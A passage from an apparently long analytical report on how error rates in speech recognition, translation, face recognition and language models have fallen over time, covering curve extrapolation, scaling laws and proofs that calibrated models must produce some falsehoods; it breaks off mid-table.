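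Rates of invented text are much higher when a recording contains no speech and the correct transcript is empty. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, the recognizer Qwen3-ASR wrote text for 25% of files that contained only noise. A version of the same recognizer had a rate of 0.014% on English speech. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40% of non-speech clips in a study cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), and for 87% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). Word error rate is undefined for such recordings because its formula divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero.

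Larger models have not solved the problem of invented text. In tests by Aparin and colleagues, Whisper's small model invented text for 73% of the non-speech clips, and large-v3 did so for 87%. Targeted changes to stop the models from writing when there is no speech worked much better. By adjusting signals inside the networks, the researchers cut the two rates to 14% and 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. After learning from examples when to write nothing, the system in *Whisper-Aware LLM* invented text for 4.5% of the noise files.

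Such fixes do not automatically reach every product that depends on Whisper. Other developers have trained their own recognizers on its transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that these recognizers can inherit Whisper's defects.

### Translations detached from the original

Translation programs make the same kind of error. A translation hallucination is output that has little or nothing to do with the source sentence. It may be fluent, or it may just repeat a phrase. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence saying that something can be detected only through rigorous checks. Their program's English version began "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

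They traced such output to two causes, one of which is memorization. They trained ten small German-English models on different random parts of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs and measured how much better the models translated a sentence when it had been in their training data. A large gain meant that the models had memorized the pair instead of learning to translate it. They then put common words, one at a time, in front of the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 others chosen at random. At least one of the words produced a hallucination for 51 of the memorized sentences, compared with one of the others.

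The other cause is bad training data. The researchers added 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the total, in several patterns. In one, they paired each of 21 English sentences with a thousand unrelated German ones. When the model trained on this data translated 21 German sentences it had not seen in training, it hallucinated nine times, usually by copying one of its training sentences word for word. A model trained on clean data did not hallucinate on any of them. Yet the two models' average scores on the normal test were almost the same, 33.3 and 33.7 BLEU (a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation). A model trained with another pattern of bad pairs scored slightly higher, 34.0, but produced repetitive nonsense for 16 of the 21 sentences. It had seen those 16 in training, each with many wrong translations.

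*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) examined how model size affects hallucination. It tested three models from the M2M family, all trained on the same data, and a fourth, SMaLL100, which other researchers had trained to imitate the largest of the three. The table gives the average share of sentences with a hallucination when translating between English and 32 other languages, with the languages grouped by how much translated text exists for training.

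| Model | Parameters | Little text | Moderate amount | Plenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The largest M2M model, which has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, produced 87% fewer hallucinations in languages with a moderate amount of training text, but only 26% fewer in languages with little. Much of that 26% reduction came from a few languages with very high hallucination rates. The median rate for languages with little training text was higher for the largest model (2.2%) than for the medium one (1.4%).

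SMaLL100 has the fewest parameters of the four, yet for languages with little text it hallucinated about a fifth as often as the largest model. Its developers gave every language pair equal weight in training and made the part of the network that produces the translation much smaller than the part that processes the source. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that this design keeps the output closer to the source, though it did not necessarily improve the translations. SMaLL100 also reproduced some of the largest model's abusive hallucinations, which the researchers traced to sentences in the training data.

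The researchers could not run the same test on ChatGPT because their detector needs access to a model's internals. In a different test, with small errors such as misspellings added to the source, ChatGPT hallucinated on fewer than 0.2% of sentences in each group of languages and never in the group with plenty of text. It failed in different ways, by translating into the wrong language, adding material, or replying that a translation was impossible. Most of these failures went away when the researchers tried again.

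For some languages, much newer language models still fail almost completely. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. Many of the translations of medical conversations were entirely invented. Some were on the right topic but unrelated to the original sentence, some had religious themes, and some were racist or violent. The study gives examples but no error rate, so it doesn't show how quickly the problem is shrinking.

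### Errors that a classifier cannot make

When a top image classifier is wrong, it has usually confused two similar categories. An invented sentence is a different kind of error. It tends to appear when the input gives the system little information, such as silence, noise or a language that was rare in its training data, and it resembles common training text. A system that must choose one label per picture cannot fail this way, so the ImageNet curve provides no evidence of how fast such failures decline.

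The speech and translation records suggest that the decline in invented text depends heavily on the input. Better systems have almost eliminated it from transcripts of clear speech and from translation between major languages. On silent audio, a larger Whisper model did no better than a small one, and the large reductions came from methods designed to fix that fault.

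## Face recognition: errors when a system may decline to match

A face recognition system calculates a similarity score for each pair of photographs and reports a match only if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can set. A low score does not establish that the photographs show different people, because poor photographs of the same person also produce low scores (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*). "No match" is therefore closer to "I don't know" than to "no", which makes face recognition the closest older parallel to a language model that can abstain.

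### False matches and missed matches

In a one-to-one check, the system compares two photographs, such as a traveler's face and their passport picture, and gives them a similarity score. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the match threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that score below it.

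In a search, the system compares one photograph with a whole gallery, and the person may or may not be in it. The corresponding rates are:

- False positive identification rate = searches that return someone, as a share of all searches for people who are not in the gallery
- False negative identification rate, or miss rate = searches that fail to return the right person, as a share of all searches for people who are in the gallery

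A miss can be an empty result or a result that names only the wrong people, and the miss rate doesn't separate the two.

Searches need much stricter thresholds than one-to-one checks, because every record in the gallery is another chance of a false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of 12 million photographs would return about 120 wrong people on average. NIST (2019) calculated that an algorithm that compares photographs one pair at a time would need a false match rate of about 1 in 10 billion to limit false positives to 1 in 400 searches of the report's largest gallery, which holds 26 million photographs.

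### Moving the threshold

Suppose an operator tests a system on 1,000 people who are in the gallery and 1,000 who are not. These numbers are invented.

| Threshold | People found | Miss rate | Strangers matched to someone | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 990 | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 970 | 3% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 10% | 1 | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 removes 99 of the 100 false matches but also loses 90 correct ones. The system is no better at recognizing faces. A better system might correctly identify 980 people while still falsely matching only one stranger.

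The reliability of a reported match also depends on what share of the people searched are on the watchlist. If 100 of an airport's 100,000 passengers are on it, the 0.70 threshold produces 97 correct matches and 999 false ones, while the 0.80 threshold produces 90 correct matches and about 100 false ones. Raising the threshold lowers the answered-error rate from 91% to 53%, so more than half of the alerts are wrong even with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

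Police investigators often use no threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for a person to review. The false positive rate is then 100%, because a search for someone who isn't in the gallery of stored photographs still returns candidates, much as a model that never abstains answers every question. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether the top candidate is the person in the photograph or that person is missing from the gallery. The classifier is meant to prevent wrongful arrests, and it worked on mugshot-quality photographs as well as on blurred ones and those of people wearing sunglasses.

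### The record since 2010

NIST called its evaluations the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when it renamed this part of the program the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers submit finished algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs. In the main tests, the developers have never had access to these photographs.

The table shows the lowest miss rates for searches with mugshots. "Top candidate" means the system used no threshold and a miss was any search that did not rank the right person first. The figures for 2013 and June 2018 come from Grother and colleagues, and those for October 2018 come from NIST. The 2023 figures come from Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* (2023), a summary of NIST's results by one of the competing companies.

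| Algorithms from | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Miss rate at that limit | Miss rate, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | 1 in 1,000 | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| June 2018, same test | 1.6 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.23% |
| June 2018, harder photographs | 12 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10.7% | 0.45% |
| October 2018 | 12 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% | 0.31% |
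| March 2023 | 12 million | 3 in 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Progress before 2013 was slow. FedScoop gives a 5% failure rate for 2010, apparently on the top-candidate measure. Grother and colleagues report that misses fell from 2010 to 2013 by about 30% for NEC, the leading developer, and 10% for others. At these rates, misses would take six years or more to halve. If NEC's 30% reduction also applied at the strict limit, its miss rate there would have been about 14% in 2010.

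Then developers switched to deep neural networks. On the repeated test, the miss rate at the strict limit halved about every 22 months between 2013 and 2018, and the top-candidate rate about every 13 months. Individual companies improved faster. For example, NEC's miss rate on the 12-million gallery fell from 20.0% to 5.8% between June and October 2018.

The test conditions changed during the larger drop, from 5.8% to 0.12% by 2023. The 2023 test allowed three times as many false positives. As the limit on false positives tightened, misses by NEC's 2018 algorithm rose gently until the limit reached about 1 in 400 and then climbed steeply. Only the old limit was strict enough to fall in the steep range. NIST (2021) also reports that a change in how the test handled unsuitable pictures, such as side views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, lowered every algorithm's miss rate.

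NIST calculated that the top-candidate rate in 2018 would have been 0.13% without known faulty pictures, which allows a fairer comparison with the 2023 rate of 0.10%. The halving time between them is more than ten years. Miss rates with a threshold probably improved more. In 2018, NEC's algorithm missed 0.4% of people in mugshots when NIST allowed 1 false positive in 100 searches. Removing faulty pictures might lower that by 0.2 points, but the rate would still be nearly twice the 0.12% achieved in 2023 under a stricter limit. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a rate of 0.10% at the old limit of 1 in 1,000. The article doesn't give the gallery size, but if the rate applies to the 12-million gallery, the halving time since 2018 was only about a year.

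### What the remaining misses were

The lowest miss rate in NIST's 2019 report was 0.038%, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. Among the misses that remained at such low rates, NIST found people who had aged, people with bruised or bandaged faces, and photographs with a second face in them, for example on a T-shirt. Other misses involved side views, pictures of objects, and records that a clerk had attached to the wrong person, none of which fairly test whether an algorithm can recognize a face from the front. Excluding the known unfair cases cut the top-candidate miss rate of NEC's best algorithm from 0.31% to 0.13%, so more than half of its apparent misses came from faults in the test, as did many of the errors on ImageNet.

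Aging no longer measurably raises the best systems' error rate in one-to-one checks of mugshots, though in 2018 it looked like a more permanent obstacle. With false positives limited to 1 in 1,000, one of Microsoft's algorithms then missed 2.7% of people whose photographs were up to two years apart and 25.9% of those whose photographs were 14 to 18 years apart. NIST called aging "essentially unavoidable" and saw no remedy except taking new photographs. But NEC's rates for the same intervals were only 0.7% and 2.7%. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) lists the best false non-match rates as of October 2026 as 0.19% for mugshots at least 12 years apart and 0.20% for mugshots in general. An error floor based on the 2018 losses from aging would have been far too high.

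A stricter threshold is a poor defense against errors with twins, because the system's score for the wrong twin is as high as many of its scores for the right person. Grother and colleagues put one twin in the gallery and searched for the other. For identical twins, all five algorithms they tested returned the wrong twin in at least 99% of searches. NIST later found that identical twins very often score above even the threshold for 1 false positive in 1,000.

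### Poor photographs and demographic groups

Results are much worse when nobody controls how the photograph is taken. With a score threshold that limited false positives to 1 in 100, an algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu missed 0.7% of people in mugshots, 1.7% in webcam pictures and 30.6% in "wild" photographs, such as press pictures. Without the threshold, it failed to rank the right person first in only 4.4% of the wild searches. In most of the wild searches it missed, the algorithm had ranked the right person first but with a score too low to report. A language model makes the same kind of mistake when it abstains on a question it would have answered correctly.

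Accuracy also varies with who is in the photograph. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* summarizes a 2019 study that tested nearly 200 algorithms on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Most of the algorithms showed a wide range of accuracy across demographic groups. A threshold chosen to give a low false match rate overall may therefore give a much higher one for a particular group. The gap may be fixable. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports the company's claim that one of its own algorithms had nearly identical false match rates across groups.

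### Has the curve flattened?

Face recognition errors have fallen for good photographs. Neurotechnology's summaries of NIST's one-to-one tests list the lowest false non-match rates, with the false match rate fixed at 1 in 100,000 for mugshots and kiosk photographs and at 1 in a million for the rest.

| Photographs | March 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 0.19% | 0.19% |
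| Visa and border photographs | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| The same, with heads at very different angles | 0.31% | 0.24% |
| Two border photographs | 0.32% | 0.28% |
| Unattended border kiosks | 3.94% | 3.34% |

At the pace measured for mugshots, the error rate would take about fifty years to halve, though because the rates are rounded to two decimals, it could take as few as 25. The best rate is no higher for photographs taken many years apart, so most of the remaining errors probably have causes that don't depend on the time between photographs. Mislabeled records could be one such cause. If they are the main one, the 0.2% largely reflects labeling errors in the test data, and the true error rate of the best systems could be well below it.

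Systems still have room to improve on worse photographs, but progress there has slowed too. The error rate for kiosk photographs takes about 15 years to halve, and the rate for heads at different angles takes about ten. The border photographs now include children aged 12 and over, so comparisons that use them are approximate. Searches may be improving faster. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when searching visa and border photographs, and now ranks first on that test. The company gave no absolute rates, so some of this gain may have been catching up with competitors.

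### Better recognition or a stricter threshold

A stricter threshold reduces false matches without any improvement in the system, but it also makes the system miss more correct matches. Microsoft's best algorithm of June 2018, searching the 12-million gallery without a threshold, missed 0.45% of the people in it and returned a candidate for every stranger. With a threshold that let through 1 stranger in 1,000, it missed 15.8%.

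Better recognition lets a system miss fewer people without making more false matches. On the test that NIST repeated, the best miss rate fell from 9.7% in 2013 to 1.6% in 2018 at the same false positive rate. An operator could instead have used the improvement to reduce false matches, by raising the threshold until misses returned to their old level. This suggests that a language model that can answer more questions correctly can abstain whenever its confidence is low and still answer most questions.

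The comparison is weaker for setting the threshold. NIST knows which people are in its gallery, so it can run 331,254 searches for people who aren't and choose the score at which only 331 of those searches produce a false positive. An operator can then adjust the threshold without retraining the system. Nobody has a complete list of the facts a language model has learned. Its developers can test it on questions with known answers, but the model must learn from training when it is likely to be right, and what it learns may not carry over to the questions people actually ask. How often it abstains can also change with the wording of a prompt, as it did when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how they would score its answers.

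## What extrapolating an error curve can and cannot show

Error rates in image, speech and face recognition fell quickly for some years and then more slowly on the usual tests. Forecasting from such a record requires assuming a formula for the curve, and formulas that fit the past data about equally well can give very different forecasts.

### Three shapes of decline

The simplest formula is steady halving:

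Error = A × 2^(−t/h)

Here A is the error rate at the start, t is the time since then and h is the halving time.

In a power law, the error rate falls by the same proportion each time t doubles:

Error = A × t^(−b)

With b = 1, the rate halves between year 1 and year 2, again by year 4 and again by year 8. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, but the rate eventually drops below any level above zero. The formula works equally well with computation in place of time.

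Either formula can also have an error floor, F, added to it, as in Error = F + A × 2^(−t/h).

A slowdown in error reduction is weak evidence of a floor. The halving time of ImageNet's top-1 error rose from three years to about eight. A floor would cause this slowdown, but so would a power law that falls toward zero.

### One series, three forecasts

As an invented example, suppose yearly tests of a system show error rates of 26%, 14%, 8% and 5%. Subtracting 2 from each leaves 24, 12, 6 and 3, so steady halving toward a floor of 2% fits the series exactly. The table compares this formula with the best-fitting versions of the two formulas that have no floor.

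| Year | Measured | Steady halving | Power law | Halving toward a 2% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 14.5% | 12.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 8% |
| 4 | 5% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 5% |
| 5 | – | 2.8% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| 9 | – | 0.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 24 | – | below 0.001% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The exact fit gives only limited support to the formula with a floor. If each test had 1,000 questions, chance would typically move the measured rates by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Steady halving comes within that margin of all four rates, and the power law does only slightly worse. The formula with a floor also has three adjustable numbers, while the others have two, so it is easier to fit to four measurements.

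The three forecasts for year 5 are fairly close, and all show further improvement. By year 9, steady halving gives an error rate one-seventh of the other two. The power law and the floor both happen to give 2.1% in that year, so even if that forecast were correct, it would not show whether the error was about to level off.

### Records on hundreds of benchmarks

Because any single data series is short, one option is to pool many of them. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) began with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish video games as fast as possible. The more often players had broken a record, the smaller the next improvement tended to be, roughly following a power law. Erdil and Sevilla then looked for the same pattern in 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021.

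They measured improvements in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. When errors are rare, each halving of the error rate lowers the log-odds by about 0.69. They fitted their formula to 254 benchmarks, leaving out the latest improvement on each, and then used it to forecast those improvements. On a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the average forecast error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for always predicting no improvement.

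Whether such a formula implies a floor depends on how fast the improvements shrink. If the second is half the size of the first, the third a third, and so on, their total grows without limit and the error rate approaches zero. This pattern corresponds to a power of −1, and any more negative power implies a floor. For example, if the second improvement is a quarter of the first and the third a ninth, the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first, and the error rate levels off above zero. Speedrunning was close to the dividing line, at −0.93, while the machine-learning benchmarks were at about −0.57, which implies no floor. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that most benchmarks were still far from their lowest possible error, but suspected that most did have a floor and that progress would slow near it.

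The data are too sparse to show much about floors. Erdil and Sevilla also tried a formula in which the improvements shrink by a fixed proportion each time, and its forecasts were almost as good, with an average error of 17.3%. Such improvements add up to a finite total, so this formula implies a floor for every benchmark. The fit used fewer than four improvements per benchmark on average. It also excluded benchmarks with fewer than three improvements, which would include any on which progress had stalled early.

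Under the formula, about one record in fifty should be an improvement ten times the recent size. But the formula is based on the number of records rather than years, so it can't be used to predict when the error rate will reach a particular level.

### The price of a lower error rate

An error curve plotted against time doesn't show how much computation each improvement took. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, plotted error against computation instead, using 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks. On ImageNet, computation rose with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took roughly 500 (2^9) times as much computation.

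In theory, halving the error could take much less compute. A statistical model generally needs at least four times as much data to halve its error. If a neural network's parameters must grow in step with its data, training compute rises at least 16-fold, because it is proportional to the product of the two.

ImageNet's best top-1 error was then about 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times more computation, even by the more optimistic of their two formulas. According to Synced (2020), they estimated that reaching 1% would cost more than $100 quintillion. They did not expect anyone to spend that, and argued that progress would stall unless methods became far more efficient. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), by the same researchers, extrapolated the trend of recent years to 5% error by 2025 and estimated the cost at $100 billion.

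The error rate did not fall to 5%. The lowest on CodeSOTA's leaderboard is still 9.0%, a result that another leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, dates to May 2022. Extrapolating the trend over time would have given a badly wrong forecast.

It is harder to judge whether cost was the obstacle, because label errors would have produced the same stall. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong. If so, a system can reach 5% error only by agreeing with more than half of the wrong labels. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel put Greedy Soups' error at 1.4% in 2022, so by that standard a system had beaten the 5% target three years early.

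The cost estimates were also unstable. In a 2022 revision covering 1,527 papers, Thompson and colleagues found that halving ImageNet's error took more than 5,000 times as much computation, ten times their earlier figure. Yet they now estimated that reaching 5% error would take only 567 times more computation, at a cost of about $1 billion, partly because the record had meanwhile fallen to 9.0%. Their alternative formula, in which computation grows exponentially as performance improves, fitted the existing data about as well but put the cost of reaching 5% at $100 trillion.

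### Why a floor on loss is not a floor on falsehood

Thompson and colleagues compared systems that different teams had built. Other researchers train many versions of one kind of model at different sizes and measure the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a correct prediction made with complete certainty has a loss of zero.

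In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the average loss of language models fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. E, the irreducible loss, would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. These "scaling laws" helped developers decide how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. They cover only pretraining, not post-training or the reasoning that current models do before they answer.

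*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets E as an estimate of the entropy of the data, meaning how unpredictable the text itself is. E does not measure a permanent minimum of error. Even an omniscient predictor would have a loss above zero, as *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out.

For example, suppose half of all writers state a fact as "She was born in 1912" and half as "Her birth year was 1912". The best possible prediction gives "She" and "Her" a probability of 50% each, for a loss of 0.69 at that word. A model could have that loss forever without writing anything false. Conversely, if every text about a battle gives the same wrong date, a model that predicts that date with certainty has no loss at that point and will give the wrong date to anyone who asks.

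Average loss can also hide many factual errors because each has so little effect on it. A model that guesses evenly among 365 possible birthdays has a loss of about 5.9 on each birthday. If one token in a million is a birthday like this, learning all of them would lower the average loss by about 0.000006.

A floor in a fitted formula may not be a real limit on the loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an example with autoencoders, which here are networks that learn to rebuild a language model's internal signals from a simplified version. A large enough autoencoder can rebuild the signals perfectly, so the researchers expected the formula to need no floor. But it fitted much worse without one, and they did not fully understand why.

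### Tests that stop measuring progress

Many language benchmarks become uninformative before anyone can see where their error rates would have settled. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 of them and found 29 saturated. They counted a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best and fifth-best models was less than about 0.6 times its standard error, a measure of how much chance could move the gap.

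The count of 29 depends on how the researchers estimated random variation in scores. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n. With 10,000 questions and scores near 90%, a benchmark could therefore count as saturated even if the top five models were 2.5 points apart. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation classes.

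Age and size predicted saturation best in an analysis of all the factors together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, which is partly built into the index because more questions mean less noise. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Free-form answers gave no more protection against saturation than multiple choice. Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

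Saturation does not mean that models have mastered a task. Five models can all score close to 40% as easily as close to 95%, and a new method may then widen the gaps between their scores again.

Researchers tend to stop using a test once it no longer separates the best models, as they did with ImageNet. The error curve for that test then ends before the point where any floor would show.

Replacing easy questions with harder ones creates a different problem, because it raises a model's error rate even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gets 2% of the easy half of a test wrong and 30% of the hard half, for an overall error rate of 16%. If the organizers drop the easy half, its error rate rises to 30%, much as scores on AA-Omniscience fell after its revision. Error rates can therefore stay steady across a series of increasingly hard tests while models improve on every kind of question.

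Record curves have the opposite bias, because they follow the best system at each date, while most people use other systems. For instance, the image models in *LiAuto-MindViT* make about twice as many errors on ImageNet as the record holder of four years earlier. Luck also makes the record look better than it is. If 20 systems each had a true error rate of 5% and made their errors independently, the lowest measured error rate among them on a 1,000-question test would typically be about 3.7%.

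### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the error rate to a tenth, or about 3.3 halvings. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "every single nine is a constant amount of work". He recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. That figure comes from memory rather than measurement, but it implies that the error rate halved every six to nine months, faster than in any sustained stretch of the image, speech or face records.

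The Technium's *The March of Nines* mentions a harsher version, in which each nine takes ten times as much effort as the last. If effort per year is constant, the error rate halves at regular intervals in Karpathy's version and follows a power law with b = 1 in the harsher one. Neither version has an error floor. With a floor of 1%, a system could approach two nines but never reach three.

The halving times of the older technologies, converted into nines, look like this:

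| Error record | Period | Years per further nine, at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | 2012–2015 | 4.5 |
| | 2015–2017 | 10 |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 2012–2015 | 10 |
| | 2015–2019 | 15 |
| | 2019–2022 | 27 |
| Face searches, top candidate | 2013–2018 | 4 |
| | 2018–2023 | more than 30 |
| Switchboard speech | 1997–early 2010s | about 37 |
| | early 2010s–2016 | 10 to 15 |
| | 2016–2022 | 46 |

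If each nine took the same time, the figures for each technology would be roughly constant, but they vary widely. Part of the apparent slowdown comes from faults in the tests. The table also tests Karpathy's claim only indirectly, because it measures time and his claim is about work. Nobody has added up the work that went into each technology, and interest in ImageNet waned after the contest ended.

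Computation is the only kind of effort that researchers have measured, and by that measure the claim fails badly. Thompson and colleagues first estimated that the computation needed for ImageNet rises with the ninth power of the reduction in error. At that rate, each further nine of accuracy, meaning a tenfold cut in errors, takes a billion times as much computation as all the progress before it. Better algorithms offset some of that increase. In their 2022 revision, the researchers estimated that three years of improved methods were worth a tenfold increase in computing power.

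The Technium also argues that adding another nine of reliability usually requires a new method, because extending the existing one won't be enough. The speech recognition record fits this well. Switchboard errors fell fastest after the switch to neural networks, and targeted fixes reduced Whisper's invented text far more than a larger model did. A forecast that extends the current pace therefore rests partly on an assumption about how often such changes will occur.

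The number of nines also depends on what one counts. If 99% of a model's statements are true and a typical answer contains 20 of them, about 18% of answers will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The model then has two nines of accuracy per statement but less than one per answer.

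## Statistical proofs that base models must sometimes err

Past error curves do not show whether an error rate has a floor. Computer scientists have proved that base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training, have such a floor for any given body of training text. If a base model's probabilities match that text, the model must state some falsehoods, and how many depends on how many facts the text left out. The proof does not apply to a model that has learned to say "I don't know", so the errors of finished assistants need another explanation. The leading explanation is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

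### Estimating what a sample has missed

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Their estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, including 50 species she has seen only once, the next bird has about a 5% chance of belonging to a species she hasn't recorded.

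This works because a record picked at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next bird. Its species would be new to the other 999 only if it appears once on the list, which is true of 50 of the 1,000 records. The birdwatcher doesn't need to know how many species exist.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this estimate to facts in training text. If 20% of the facts in a model's training text appear only once, about 20% of the facts in new text of the same kind will be absent from the training text.

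### Why a calibrated model invents facts

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Its example is what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why.

The proof also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated text generator produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. If 20% of the facts in real text are absent from the model's training text, about 20% of its output must consist of statements that are absent too. Among such statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones and the model cannot distinguish them, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it would assign zero probability to every new fact and so predict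 new text badly.

For at least 99% of possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest result is:

Hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. The result assumes that all statements absent from the training text are on average equally likely to be true. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, which makes the result conservative.

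The minimum error rate differs greatly between kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, so the proof does not imply that models will invent references. Early chatbots were nevertheless notorious for doing so, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store every title. They also find no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

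Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in the same setting any model, calibrated or not, will very probably produce falsehoods if it puts probability on statements outside its training data. They also show that more data alone cannot eliminate the falsehoods as long as the model keeps producing such statements. Their proof, too, assumes that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to multiply can correctly state products that were not in its training data, so the proof does not apply to such statements.

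### Generating text and checking it

Kalai and Vempala's main proof left out questions and abstentions. OpenAI's September 2025 preprint added both, and Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in May 2026. Their proof compares producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| for the number in each. The researchers imagine a test in which half of the items come from real, error-free text and the other half are random picks from E. They turn the language model into a judge by a simple rule: a response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of test items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The model's own error rate as a writer, err, then satisfies:

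err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, using the responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. It is the absolute difference between those responses' share of the model's output and their share of real text.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make. One is accepting a false response. Each false response the judge accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to its error rate, because half of the test is divided equally among the |E| false responses. The judge accepts only responses that the model produces with probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted false response adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate, err.

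The other mistake is to reject a valid response. If the valid responses that the judge rejects make up 20% of real text, they add 10 percentage points to its error rate. When δ is zero, responses below the cutoff also make up 20% of the model's output. Very few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid responses and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are false and add nearly 20 percentage points to err, again about twice what the rejected valid responses add to the judge's error rate.

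The factor of 2 therefore comes from the even split of the test. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* attributes the factor to mistakes that accumulate as a model predicts one word after another, but the proof treats each response as a whole.

Suppose a model has never read a particular person's birthday, real text always gives the correct date, and "I don't know" also counts as a valid response. There are then 364 false responses and two valid ones. The table shows the formula applied to three hypothetical models.

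| What the model does | err_iiv | δ | Minimum error by the formula | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every date equally often | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | none | 100% |
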